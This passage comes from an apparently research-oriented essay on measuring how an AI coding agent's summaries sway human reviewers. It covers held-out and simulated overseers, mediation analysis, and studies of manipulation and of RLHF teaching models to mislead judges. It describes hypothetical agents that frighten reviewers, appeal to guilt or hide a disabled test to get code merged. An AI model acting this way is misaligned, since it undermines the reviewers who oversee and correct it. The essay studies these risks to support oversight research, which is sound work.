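With only the top and bottom rows, the company would find that the summary lowers rejections by 15 points for flawed requests and 14 points for sound ones. It would probably conclude that the agent makes reviewers a little too lenient about everything. The middle row shows that, for sound requests, the facts alone account for 12 of the 14 points, so most of the fall comes from reviewers understanding the code better, which the company would have mistaken for leniency. For flawed requests, the facts raise the rejection rate by 5 points, and the agent's summary then leaves it 20 points below the rate with the neutral report, so comparing only two groups understates the harm by 5 points.

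The repair is incomplete because the agent may know things that the report's author doesn't. If the author misses the reason for the odd line of code, reviewers with the neutral report will reject it, and the agent's accurate explanation will look like mere persuasion. But an author who asks the agent for its reasons may pass on the agent's selection of facts to the readers. As a compromise, an engineer who isn't judging any requests could test each claim in the agent's summary and add the true ones to what the log shows. Some claims, such as why the agent preferred one design to another, may be impossible to check. The company should keep a list of these, since they could explain part of the remaining gap.

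### Fact-checkers with and without an AI assistant

Google DeepMind has run experiments with a similar structure. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to judge whether sentences written by the company's Gemini model were accurate. Trained fact-checkers had already established the right answers. An AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers split the participants into ten groups, averaging 72 people each, and showed each group a different part of the assistant's output or none of it.

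The main results concern 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. Its verdicts on these were right only 60.5% of the time.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

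The 45% figure follows from the others if the judgements were spread evenly over the sentences. Seeing the evidence helped people when the assistant was right and did them no detectable harm when it was wrong. Seeing the assistant's conclusions as well helped them further when it was right, but lowered their accuracy by about 19 points when it was wrong. If Jain and colleagues had compared only people who saw everything with people who saw nothing, they would have found an overall difference too small to distinguish from chance.

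In a further experiment, people could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right, but when the assistant was wrong, they still did significantly worse with its conclusions than without them. Showing people two opposing arguments prevented this harm but also removed the benefit, leaving their overall accuracy at 64.9%, about the same as with no help.

These experiments don't directly measure influence on correction. People judged Gemini's sentences, but the influence came from a separate assistant. The outcome was accuracy, which falls by the same amount whether someone rejects a true sentence or accepts a false one. The assistant also chose the quotations, so the group that saw only evidence was still exposed to its selection. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be a report made entirely of extracts the agent picked from its own log. A company that copied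 this design would need someone else to pick the extracts.

### Judges who did not train the model

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a language model on human feedback makes people approve more wrong answers. The researchers compared two models before and after this training. One answered questions about long texts, and 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer. The other wrote short programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one. Nobody saw the same question twice or knew which version of the model had produced an answer. The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with a reward model made for the task and with a general one.

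| Training | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved, before training | Wrong answers approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The judges of the question-answering model were held out from training, because its reward models had learned from other people's judgements. The programming judges were not fully held out, because Wen and colleagues had watched them work in a pilot, noticed that they relied on a few simple tests, and rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available.

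Later work casts doubt on the cause of these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut the texts so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the texts. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full texts and used a newer model, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not test the other two kinds of training or repeat the human study. In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers defended their choices, arguing that many developers shorten texts and that people in a hurry can't check long ones either. The approval rates still show how people responded to these particular models, but they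 are weak evidence that ordinary training would have the same effect.

### Contamination

Held-out overseers don't always stay held out. A colleague may tell them over lunch what the agent said about a request. If a share c of the held-out group effectively knows what the summaries contain, and those people decide as exposed reviewers do, then

measured influence = (1 − c) × true influence

If the true influence is −20 points and a quarter of the held-out group is contaminated, the measured influence is −15. Researchers can roughly estimate c, the contaminated fraction, by asking reviewers at the end of the study what they had heard about the agent. Assigning whole teams at random helps prevent contamination.

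Contamination can enlarge the estimate as well as shrink it. A held-out reviewer who hears that the agent once deleted a test may become more suspicious than anyone in the exposed group. The gap between the groups then grows for a reason unrelated to the summaries under study.

Shared norms are harder to remove than gossip. Suppose the company's review guidelines allow a request through if the summary reports that all tests pass, because the people who wrote them had come to trust the agent. A held-out reviewer who applies the same guidelines to a test report will be lenient without having read a summary. AI developers often create shared norms deliberately. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how InstructGPT's researchers wrote the labelers' instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and favoured applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. New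 judges trained on the same instructions could overlook the same problems as the old ones. To avoid this, a company would have to recruit some held-out reviewers from outside and give them only its written standard for a warranted correction.

Earlier use of the system is another source of contamination, and it can complicate results, as in Jain and colleagues' experiments. In their main comparison, nobody belonged to more than one of the ten groups, but in a later round they let people from earlier rounds take part again, including in the group without assistance. That group's accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences was 74.1%, up from 67.3%. The search results and quotations no longer helped, and people who saw everything, including the assistant's confidence, were less accurate (70.0%) than people working alone. Jain and colleagues attribute the change to practice. But some of the people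 working alone had probably used the assistant before and may have picked up its way of checking claims, so the comparison can't separate the effect of practice from that of exposure to the assistant.

Recruiting people who have never used any such system would avoid this problem, but they are becoming harder to find, especially among professional developers, and those who remain are unlikely to be typical. A developer who has avoided coding agents for years may distrust them or do work where they are of little use, and either could affect how often that developer rejects code. The company would then be comparing groups that differ in more than their exposure.

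Holding people out from one system is usually more practical than holding them out from all systems. The company can randomly assign some new reviewers to work without its agent's summaries, even if they have used other agents elsewhere. The comparison then measures what this agent adds to reviewers' existing habits. If everyone has already learned from using other agents to trust a confident summary, the estimate will leave out the effect of that trust on how they review, because both groups share it. No present-day comparison group can recover that effect. Companies that want to measure it later should record how people review now, while some still work without such systems.

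### Predicting what an uninvolved person would decide

When held-out people are scarce, a company might ask only a few of them and predict the others' answers. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a similar way to supervise AI systems. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, a system that needs feedback on a decision first flips a coin that lands heads perhaps once in 100,000 flips. It consults a person, who may take hours to answer, only if the coin lands heads. Either way, it predicts what the person would say if the coin had landed heads, and acts on that prediction. The occasional consultations provide data for the predictions and keep the person from forgetting how to do the job.

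Christiano intended this arrangement to reduce the human effort that careful oversight takes, but a company could also use it to measure influence. It would send a random few of the agent's requests to held-out reviewers, train a separate model to predict their decisions, and compare the predictions for all requests with what exposed reviewers did. The selection has to be random because a company that consulted held-out reviewers only about worrying requests would learn little about how they treat ordinary ones. In Arbital's description, the system gives the human "relevant context", but an agent that chooses the context can influence the answer. To measure influence, the company would therefore have to draw the context for both the held-out reviewers and the predictive model from the independent evidence, a condition the original proposal doesn't spell out.

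In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people using an agent to carry out 400 tasks on the web, then tested whether models could predict the steps at which someone would intervene. People intervened at about 15% of the steps in the test data, so a model that always predicted "no intervention" was right 85% of the time, even though it would put the correction rate at zero. The F1 score is a fairer measure. It combines the share of predicted interventions that happened with the share of actual interventions that the model predicted. A perfect model scores 1, and one that predicted an intervention at every step scored 0.26. Three commercial models from 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.20 and 0.29, and the best model that Guo and colleagues trained on the recordings scored 0.30.

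Newer models may well do better. A study of influence also requires less accuracy, because it needs the right correction rate over many requests and can tolerate mistakes about single requests as long as they cancel out. Only a comparison with real decisions can establish whether the mistakes cancel out.

### Overseers simulated by language models

An easier substitute is to tell a language model to play the reviewer, without giving it any recorded decisions to learn from. Such a simulated overseer doesn't get tired and can't be influenced by exposed colleagues, but the evidence so far suggests that it is too agreeable. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators deal with the same customer-service agent on 165 tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers,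 who volunteered more information and complained less when something went wrong. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. Zhou and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to coding, but a simulated reviewer that behaved the same way would correct the agent too rarely.

The choice of simulator can also affect the results. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a company with reviewers in several countries could get a better estimate for some offices than for others.

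Giving a model detailed information about a person improves its simulation of them less than one might expect. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built simulations of individuals, or "twins", from their answers to more than 500 questions and compared them with the same people in 19 new studies. The average correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was only about 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. On average, the twins were no more accurate than simulations given only basic facts such as age, education and political party. A simulated version of the company's strictest reviewer might therefore not be strict.

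Language models do better at predicting the average result of an experiment, which is closer to what a study of influence needs. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects across 70 survey experiments. The published version, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026), also reports high correlations but adds that the models systematically overestimate effect sizes. A model could therefore correctly rank five summary styles by how much they discourage rejection and still greatly exaggerate the influence of each.

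Exaggeration is a particular problem for a company that wants to show that its agent has hardly any influence. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) compared Chiron, a model trained specifically to predict human behaviour, with four general-purpose models. Where real people had shown no significant effect, Chiron correctly predicted no effect in 14 comparisons, while the other models did so in 2 to 5. Its predicted effects also correlated more strongly with the real ones (0.87, against 0.54 to 0.70). Specialised training evidently helps, but these results do not show how well Chiron would predict the behaviour of professional reviewers when an agent adapts its summaries to them.

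A company also can't validate a simulation just by checking whether its answers look human. Li (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries to compare how lifelike simulated answers were with how accurately they reproduced the experiment's effects. Realism and accuracy were only weakly related, and choosing the most lifelike simulation sometimes made the estimated effects less accurate. For the coding agent, a simulated reviewer could reject the usual 20% of requests and write convincing comments, but still react to a misleading summary very differently from a person.

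Simulated overseers are safest to use alongside a smaller number of real ones. van Loon and Kanopka (2026) show how to combine predictions for everyone in an experiment with real responses from some of them, without biasing the estimated effect. In a simplified version for the coding agent, suppose a simulated held-out reviewer judges 2,000 requests and rejects 14%. Real held-out reviewers judge a random 200 of those requests and reject 21%, while the simulated reviewer rejected 15% of the same 200. The simulation therefore underestimates the rejection rate by about 6 points, and the corrected estimate for all 2,000 requests is 14% + 6 = 20%. If exposed reviewers rejected 13%, the agent's estimated influence is −7 points, compared with −1 using the simulation alone.

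The correction works only if the 200 requests are a random sample and the simulator hasn't trained on the decisions about them. The benefit also depends on how often the simulated and real reviewers agree about the same request. If their decisions are unrelated, the other 1,800 predictions add no useful information, and the company would do better to rely on the 200 human decisions alone.

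## Telling informative influence from manipulative influence

A security scanner flags 100 of the coding agent's pull requests because each appears to contain a password. Reviewers who read a neutral report of the alarm reject 40 of them. If the agent's summary shows, truthfully, that the supposed password is dummy text in a test file, rejections fall to 20. They also fall to 20 if the summary instead warns that any delay will lose the company its largest customer and that the reviewer will have to explain why. The influence on correction is −20 percentage points in both cases, even though the second summary frightened reviewers instead of informing them.

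Estimating influence separately for warranted corrections only partly solves this problem. When the code happens to be sound, the frightening summary prevents only needless rejections, so its results look the same as the informative summary's. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know how each summary influenced the decision.

### Splitting an effect by route

A mediator is a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. In this invented example, the mediator is the reviewer's mood, M, which is 1 if the reviewer is worried about the consequences of rejecting the request and 0 if they are calm. The agent's summary contains facts that the neutral report lacks, and it also makes reviewers worry.

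| | Neutral report | Agent's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who are worried | 20% | 60% |
| Rejection rate among calm reviewers | 42% | 35% |
| Rejection rate among worried reviewers | 32% | 10% |
| Overall rejection rate | 40% | 20% |

Let a be 1 for the agent's summary and 0 for the neutral report. M(a) is the reviewer's mood after reading a, and Y(a, m) is 1 if the reviewer would reject the request after reading a in mood m. A direct effect is one that does not pass through the mediator, which here is mood. Pearl (2013) distinguishes two versions of the direct effect in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001.

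The controlled direct effect holds everyone in the same mood:

CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)]

If mood is unrelated to anything else that affects the decision, this is 35 − 42 = −7 points when everyone is calm and 10 − 32 = −22 when everyone is worried.

The natural direct effect leaves each reviewer in whatever mood the neutral report would have produced, and changes only the facts:

NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

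The neutral report leaves 80% of reviewers calm and 20% worried. With the agent's facts, reviewers in those moods would reject 0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 10% = 30% of requests, so the natural direct effect is 30 − 40 = −10 points. The natural indirect effect gives everyone the agent's facts and changes only the mood:

NIE = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]

This is 20 − 30 = −10 points. The two effects add up to the total of −20, so half of the influence comes through the facts and half through the mood. The indirect effect has no controlled version, because holding mood constant cannot block the direct route.

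Natural effects describe what would happen if somebody disabled a route. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin affects their recovery. The manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work if it no longer caused headaches. Similarly, the software company might ask whether the agent's summaries would still reduce rejections if an editor removed everything alarming from them.

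A path-specific effect extends the idea to any set of paths in the diagram. It measures how the reviewer's decision would change if the agent's summary replaced the neutral report along the chosen paths, while everything else stayed as if the reviewer had read the neutral report. A company could use it to measure how much the summary influences reviewers through their beliefs, excluding its influence through their feelings and attention.

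### Training an agent to ignore a route

The same split can go into an agent's training. Farquhar and colleagues define part of an agent's environment as "delicate" if it is both subtle, meaning that designers would struggle to write a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate attempts to change it can easily do harm. They give five reasons why something might be subtle:

- Nobody can defensibly rank its possible states.
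- A ranking exists, but the designers may not be able to describe it.
- The agent could tamper with whatever enforces the reward.
- The law forbids rewarding it.
- The designers have deliberately left it to somebody else.

A reviewer's state of mind fits at least the first and last of these. The company can't specify how worried a good reviewer should be, and it employs reviewers so that someone other than the agent judges the code.

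Farquhar and colleagues propose a path-specific objective, which rewards the agent only for effects that don't pass through the delicate state. If Z is the delicate state, a the agent's action and ā a default action, the agent maximises

E[U(a, Z(ā))]

where Z(ā) is the state that would have followed the default. Suppose the coding agent earns 1 for a merge and 0 for a rejection. Its frightening summary earns 0.8 on average under the ordinary objective. With the neutral report as the default, the new objective values that summary at only 0.7, because reviewers in the mood left by the neutral report would reject 30% of requests. A plain summary of the same facts would also earn 0.7, so the agent gains nothing by frightening anyone.

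In a small simulation, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. Such an agent, whose rewards are calculated as if the person were still on the path, goes the long way. But if the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way. A coding agent trained like this might likewise take advantage of a reviewer who was already frightened.

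Farquhar and colleagues suggest setting the default by simulating a trustworthy policy, forecasting how the state would change by itself, or freezing the state at its starting value. They acknowledge that designers must also draw the right diagram, measure states of mind, and make an ethical decision about which states are delicate. Even then, the agent can change a delicate state as a side effect, as happened to users' preferences in their simulated recommender system.

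### Why experiments cannot recover the split

An obvious way to measure the indirect effect is to run two experiments. The first finds out how much the summary worries reviewers, the second finds out how much worry changes their decisions, and the researchers multiply the results. Imai (2022), in *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms*, gives a counterexample in which both links average +0.2 but the indirect effect is −0.2. Ten imaginary reviewers can produce these figures:

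| Reviewers | Effect of the summary on worry | Effect of worry on rejecting | Effect of the summary through worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 6 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

Multiplying the averages gives +0.04, which has the wrong sign. This happens because the people the summary worries are not the ones who become stricter when worried.

The natural effects in the worked example have the same problem. The 30% rejection rate combines the decisions of people who read the agent's summary with the moods of people who read the neutral report, so no group of reviewers rejected requests at that rate. Observing it directly would require putting a reviewer in the mood the neutral report produces and then having them read the agent's facts. Pearl notes that this would mean testing the same people twice, and reviewers remember what they have read.

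The calculation therefore relies on an assumption called cross-world independence:

Y(1, m) is independent of M(0), for every mood m

The cross-world independence assumption is that how a reviewer would feel after the neutral report is independent of how they would decide after the agent's summary in a given mood. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, show how this assumption can fail undetected. They imagine researchers studying how much knee surgery improves quality of life through its effect on walking speed. A gene slows people's walking if they don't have the surgery and causes unpleasant scars if they do. The people who would walk slowly without surgery are therefore the ones whose lives it improves least. Researchers can't see this link in either group's data, because the gene affects only walking in one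 group and only quality of life in the other.

Similarly, a neutral list of risks may worry a reviewer who has lived through a serious outage but leave colleagues calm. The agent's summary worries everyone equally, but this reviewer also distrusts its alarming tone and rejects more requests. The calculation gets the split wrong because it treats the few people worried by the neutral list as typical readers of the summary.

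Some splits cannot be measured even without a hidden trait of this kind. Suppose worry makes reviewers check the code more carefully but also makes them afraid of blame for delays. The company considers the extra checking fair and the fear of blame manipulative, and wants to measure only the first. It must then imagine reviewers who check the code with the level of worry the summary caused, but fear blame only as much as they would with the level of worry the neutral report would have caused. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable like worry a "recanting witness" because it takes one value along one path and a conflicting value along another. They proved that when a diagram contains one, no experiment on the variables in the diagram can determine the path-specific effect. If there is none, and no hidden cause affects two of the variables,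 experiments can determine it.

Their proof uses two models that agree on the result of every experiment. Applied to worry, with three equally large groups of reviewers, the models look like this:

| | Model 1, neutral report | Model 1, agent's summary | Model 2, neutral report | Model 2, agent's summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | Worried | Calm | Calm | Calm |
| Second third | Calm | Worried | Calm | Worried |
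| Last third | Calm | Worried | Worried | Worried |

In both models, two-thirds of reviewers are calm after the neutral report and one-third after the summary. But the summary turns two-thirds of reviewers from calm to worried in the first model and only one-third in the second, and the path-specific effect depends on that share. When Avin and colleagues add the remaining variables, the probability they want to calculate is 1 in one model and 5/6 in the other, although every experiment still gives the same results in both. They mention an exception for linear models, where a given change in one variable always shifts the next by the same amount.

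Farquhar and colleagues cite this theorem to explain why experiments can't identify their objective when an agent acts over more than one step. (Their paper states the condition backwards but applies it correctly.) The agent's first action changes the rest of the environment, which then affects both the delicate state and the reward, so there is a recanting witness. They avoid this problem by calculating the objective in simulations, where they can add the missing assumptions, but a company has no comparable simulation of its reviewers' feelings.

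### What experiments can show

The best alternative is to change the question from how the summary works inside the reviewer's head to which part of the summary has the effect. Robins and Richardson (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, develop this approach, in which researchers divide a treatment into components and vary each separately. For the coding agent, the components are the facts in the summary and the way it presents them. An engineer writes the two missing combinations, and the company randomly assigns requests to four groups:

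| Rejection rate | Plain wording | Agent's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral report's facts | 40% | 36% |
| Agent's facts | 30% | 20% |

Every figure now comes from real decisions, so researchers don't have to assume anything about people in two conditions at once. The agent's wording lowers rejections by 4 points when paired with the neutral report's facts and by 10 when paired with the agent's facts. The facts account for the rest of the 20-point drop, which is 16 points in the first case and 10 in the second. Wording and facts reinforce each other, so no single split is correct, and a study should report all four rates.

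These results match the natural effects only if the wording works entirely through mood and the facts don't affect mood. The second condition often fails, since a true statement that customers may lose data is frightening however it is worded. Even so, the company may find the four-group results more useful than the natural effects, because it can edit a summary's wording but can't set a reviewer's mood. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) notes that this approach also helps researchers clarify what they want to know, because they have to say exactly how they would divide the treatment.

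It is hard to change only the wording of a summary, because readers draw factual conclusions from wording. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, found that describing an imaginary country as a democracy also changed people's beliefs about where it was. A reviewer who reads an urgent summary may similarly conclude that the agent has found something serious. The company can check for this by asking reviewers a few factual questions after they decide, such as whether the tests passed and what a delay would cost. If the answers differ between the two wordings, the wording affects decisions partly by changing what reviewers believe.

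A smaller design gives every reviewer the same checked list of facts and varies only the wording around it. This needs two groups instead of four, but it can't reveal whether the agent misleads people by leaving things out. It may also understate the effect of wording in ordinary work. In the example, the wording lowers rejections by 10 points when it accompanies the facts the agent normally selects, but the company would find a fall of only 4 points if it used the neutral report's facts.

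Researchers who want to study mood can try to shift it, for instance by telling a random half of reviewers that nobody will blame them for a delay. This will make some of them worry less but won't affect others. *Experimental Designs for Identifying Causal Mechanisms* calls this an encouragement design and shows that it can still be informative about part of the population.

Finally, researchers can calculate every value of the natural effects that fits their data, instead of choosing one by assumption. With the agent's facts, 35% of reviewers would reject if calm and 10% would reject if worried. The data don't show which mood the neutral report would have left each of them in. At one extreme, it would leave each of these people in the mood in which they reject, and the rejection rate would be 35% + 10% = 45%. At the other, it would leave as many as possible in the opposite mood. Only 20%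 of reviewers are worried after the neutral report, so at least 35% − 20% = 15% would still reject. Andrews and Didelez's formula for these bounds gives the same limits.

Subtracting the neutral report's 40% puts the natural direct effect between −25 and +5 points. The direct and indirect effects sum to −20, so the indirect effect also lies between −25 and +5. The data are therefore compatible with either the facts or the mood explaining the whole reduction in rejections. The estimate of −10 points for each effect came from the assumption, and a larger sample would not narrow the range.

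Even these bounds hold only if nothing else, such as tiredness, affects both mood and the decision. Otherwise, the direct effect could be anywhere from −40 to +54 points. Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025) proved in *Bounds for causal mediation effects* that merely imagining the treatment divided into components does not tighten the bounds in this situation. To get a more precise answer, the company has to run the four-group experiment.

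### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (March 2026) is the largest study to measure both manipulative tactics and their results. It had 10,101 participants across nine experiments, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). The model tested was Gemini 3 Pro.

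Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how far they supported police use of live facial recognition, how they would divide $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two invented food supplements they preferred. About a third then turned over flip cards that argued mainly for one side. The rest exchanged at least five messages with the model, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. Under "explicit steering", the model's instructions also included particular manipulative tactics to use. Under "non-explicit steering", they omitted the tactics and prohibited deceiving anyone or inventing misinformation.

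Afterwards, participants gave their view again. The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if it moved at least halfway towards the extreme on the participant's original side, and as flipped if it crossed the midpoint to the side that the model or cards favoured. Participants could then make a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, and a financial one, such as donating part of their bonus or staking it on their investment plan. At the end, they learned that the organisations and products were fictitious.

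The appendices report odds ratios relative to the flip cards, with 95% intervals. A value above 1 means the outcome was more likely after talking to the model.

| Outcome | Steering | Finance | Public policy | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Explicit | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
| | Non-explicit | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |
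| Belief flipped | Explicit | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| | Non-explicit | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |
| Commitment in principle | Explicit | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
| | Non-explicit | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) |
| Commitment of money | Explicit | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |
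| | Non-explicit | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

The largest ratio, 4.76, corresponds to a rise from 17% of participants with the cards to 49% with the explicitly steered model, so the probability roughly tripled. Behaviour changed less than beliefs. In finance, 62% of participants staked some of their bonus after explicit steering, compared with 52% after the cards.

Some of the variation between domains comes from the cards the model was compared with. The health cards, which took the form of customer reviews, strengthened 58% of beliefs, while the finance cards strengthened only 17%. A model has much less room to outdo the health cards, so the low ratios for health don't show that people are hard to influence on that subject. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or US in 22 of 24 comparisons, but these comparisons pooled everyone in each country,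 including people who saw only cards. They therefore show that people in different countries changed their minds or made commitments at different rates, but not that the model influenced them to different degrees.

To measure the model's tactics, the researchers had another language model search its public policy conversations for eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- disparaging an outside group
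- casting doubt on other sources of information
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency

At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses with explicit steering and 8.8% without it, but participants' reactions hardly differed. Beliefs grew stronger in 56% of cases with explicit steering and 55% without, and 15% of participants donated money in each condition. None of the four public policy outcomes showed a statistically significant difference between the two kinds of steering. Explicit steering had a clear advantage on one outcome in finance and two in health, but the researchers didn't count cues in those domains.

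Individual cues also gave mixed results. People changed their beliefs more often in conversations where the model disparaged an outside group or cast doubt on other sources, and less often where it appealed to fear or guilt. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear or guilt because the person was already resisting.

Unreliable counting could also hide a real relationship. The judging model was 95% accurate on clear examples, but its labels matched human labels only 57% of the time on a harder set of mostly borderline cases. Still, such errors are unlikely to explain a threefold difference in cues. The safest conclusion is that a low count of manipulative phrases is poor evidence that a model has little influence.

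The study did not test decisions to correct the model. Nobody could stop Gemini, reject its work or report it, and its instructions concerned petitions and supplements, not its own future. The experiments also can't separate the effect of facts from the effect of presentation, because the model chose both in both steering conditions. To study oversight, researchers could keep the two steering conditions, give the model the goal of getting its code approved, and replace the flip cards with a neutral report.

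### Three definitions of manipulation

Researchers must define manipulation before starting any such study. One definition depends on how the influence works, another on what it causes, and a third on whether the person would accept it on reflection. Some ordinary cases count as manipulation under one definition but not another.

| What happens | By process | By outcome | By reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
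| The agent frightens a reviewer into merging sound code | Manipulation | Not manipulation | Probably manipulation |
| The agent appeals to guilt, but the reviewer rejects the flawed code anyway | Attempted manipulation | Not manipulation | Nothing for the reviewer to accept or regret |
| The agent calmly leaves out a disabled test, and the reviewer merges a bug | Manipulation if deliberate | Manipulation | Manipulation |

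Google DeepMind's researchers define manipulation by its process, as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. Rational persuasion offers facts and arguments, and works only if they hold up to the person's scrutiny. The best argument for defining manipulation this way is that it wrongs people even when it fails or happens to lead them to a good decision. For example, a reviewer whom the agent frightened into the right answer was no longer checking the agent's work. The definition also lets developers look for manipulative tactics before releasing a system, without waiting for anyone to be harmed.

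On this view, a study should count manipulative tactics and measure the effect of presentation while holding the facts fixed. But a list of tactics will always be incomplete. For example, none of the eight cues covers leaving out an inconvenient fact, which may be the easiest way for a coding agent to mislead a reviewer.

Reviewers' own reports would be an unreliable way to identify manipulation. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer them. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. They flagged flattery and excessive agreement only 4% of the time, yet followed 77% of the recommendations that came with them. Warnings at the moment of manipulation lowered the share of steered recommendations that people followed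 from 71.7% to 53.7%, but did not make people noticeably better at spotting manipulation themselves. People can evidently resist manipulation without recognising it, so a study should record their decisions as well as any manipulation they report.

The outcome view has support in law. According to Google DeepMind's summary, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. This approach suits a software company, which mainly cares whether bad code gets through. An agent's appeal to guilt does no damage if everyone ignores it. Counting outcomes also detects techniques that nobody has catalogued, which can do a great deal of damage, without anyone having to interpret the agent's words.

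A study would then measure the influence on warranted corrections, and perhaps the harm from bugs that reviewers let through. But an agent that frightened reviewers only when its code was sound would pass this test. Such an agent resembles the manipulate-invert chatbot, whose users were safe only while its judgement was good. Researchers also can't ethically cause significant harm in an experiment, so they have to use minor harms and infer the effects of more serious ones.

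Under the third view, the test is whether the person would accept the influence if they understood exactly how it had worked. This test handles cases that are difficult for the other two views. An alarming message about a real emergency plays on fear, but most reviewers would be glad of it afterwards. One reviewer might want the agent to nag them about security while another would resent it, and the test allows for both preferences. It also leaves the judgement to the person whose decision the agent influenced.

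To apply it, researchers could show reviewers the neutral report after they have decided, point out how the agent's summary differed, and ask whether they stand by the decision and whether they mind having been influenced this way. Graham and Coppock (2021) found that people who are asked how information changed their attitude often describe the attitude they now hold instead of the change. Asking what they would have thought without the information greatly reduced this bias. Researchers should therefore ask reviewers what they would have decided after reading only the neutral report. In a randomised study, some reviewers do read only that report, so researchers can compare the exposed reviewers' answers, as a group, with the decisions those reviewers made. If 35% of the exposed reviewers believe they would have rejected the request and 40% of the comparison group actually did, the exposed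 reviewers underestimate how much the summary influenced them.

People may still defend a decision because they made it. A deeper problem is that months of working with an agent may have changed the standards they use to judge its influence on them. A reviewer who has come to believe that speed matters more than testing will sincerely endorse a summary that persuaded them to skip the tests. Researchers could put the same question to held-out reviewers, whose standards the agent has had less chance to change. If the two groups disagree, the company has to decide which group's judgment to use.

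## Estimating influence from deployment records

A company that can't spare reviewers for an experiment still has software logs, which record prompts, actions, approvals and interruptions. Logs cover far more decisions than most experiments. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions, with more than 229,000 prompts, from developers using coding agents on their own public projects. These developers were doing real work, so accepting bad code had consequences.

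But ordinary logs have no neutral-report group for comparison, and they miss many corrections.

### Corrections that leave no trace

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits before a run, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. A count of interruptions measures only the third kind. A developer who bars the agent from the database before a run has less reason to interrupt it later, so the count could fall even when oversight improves.

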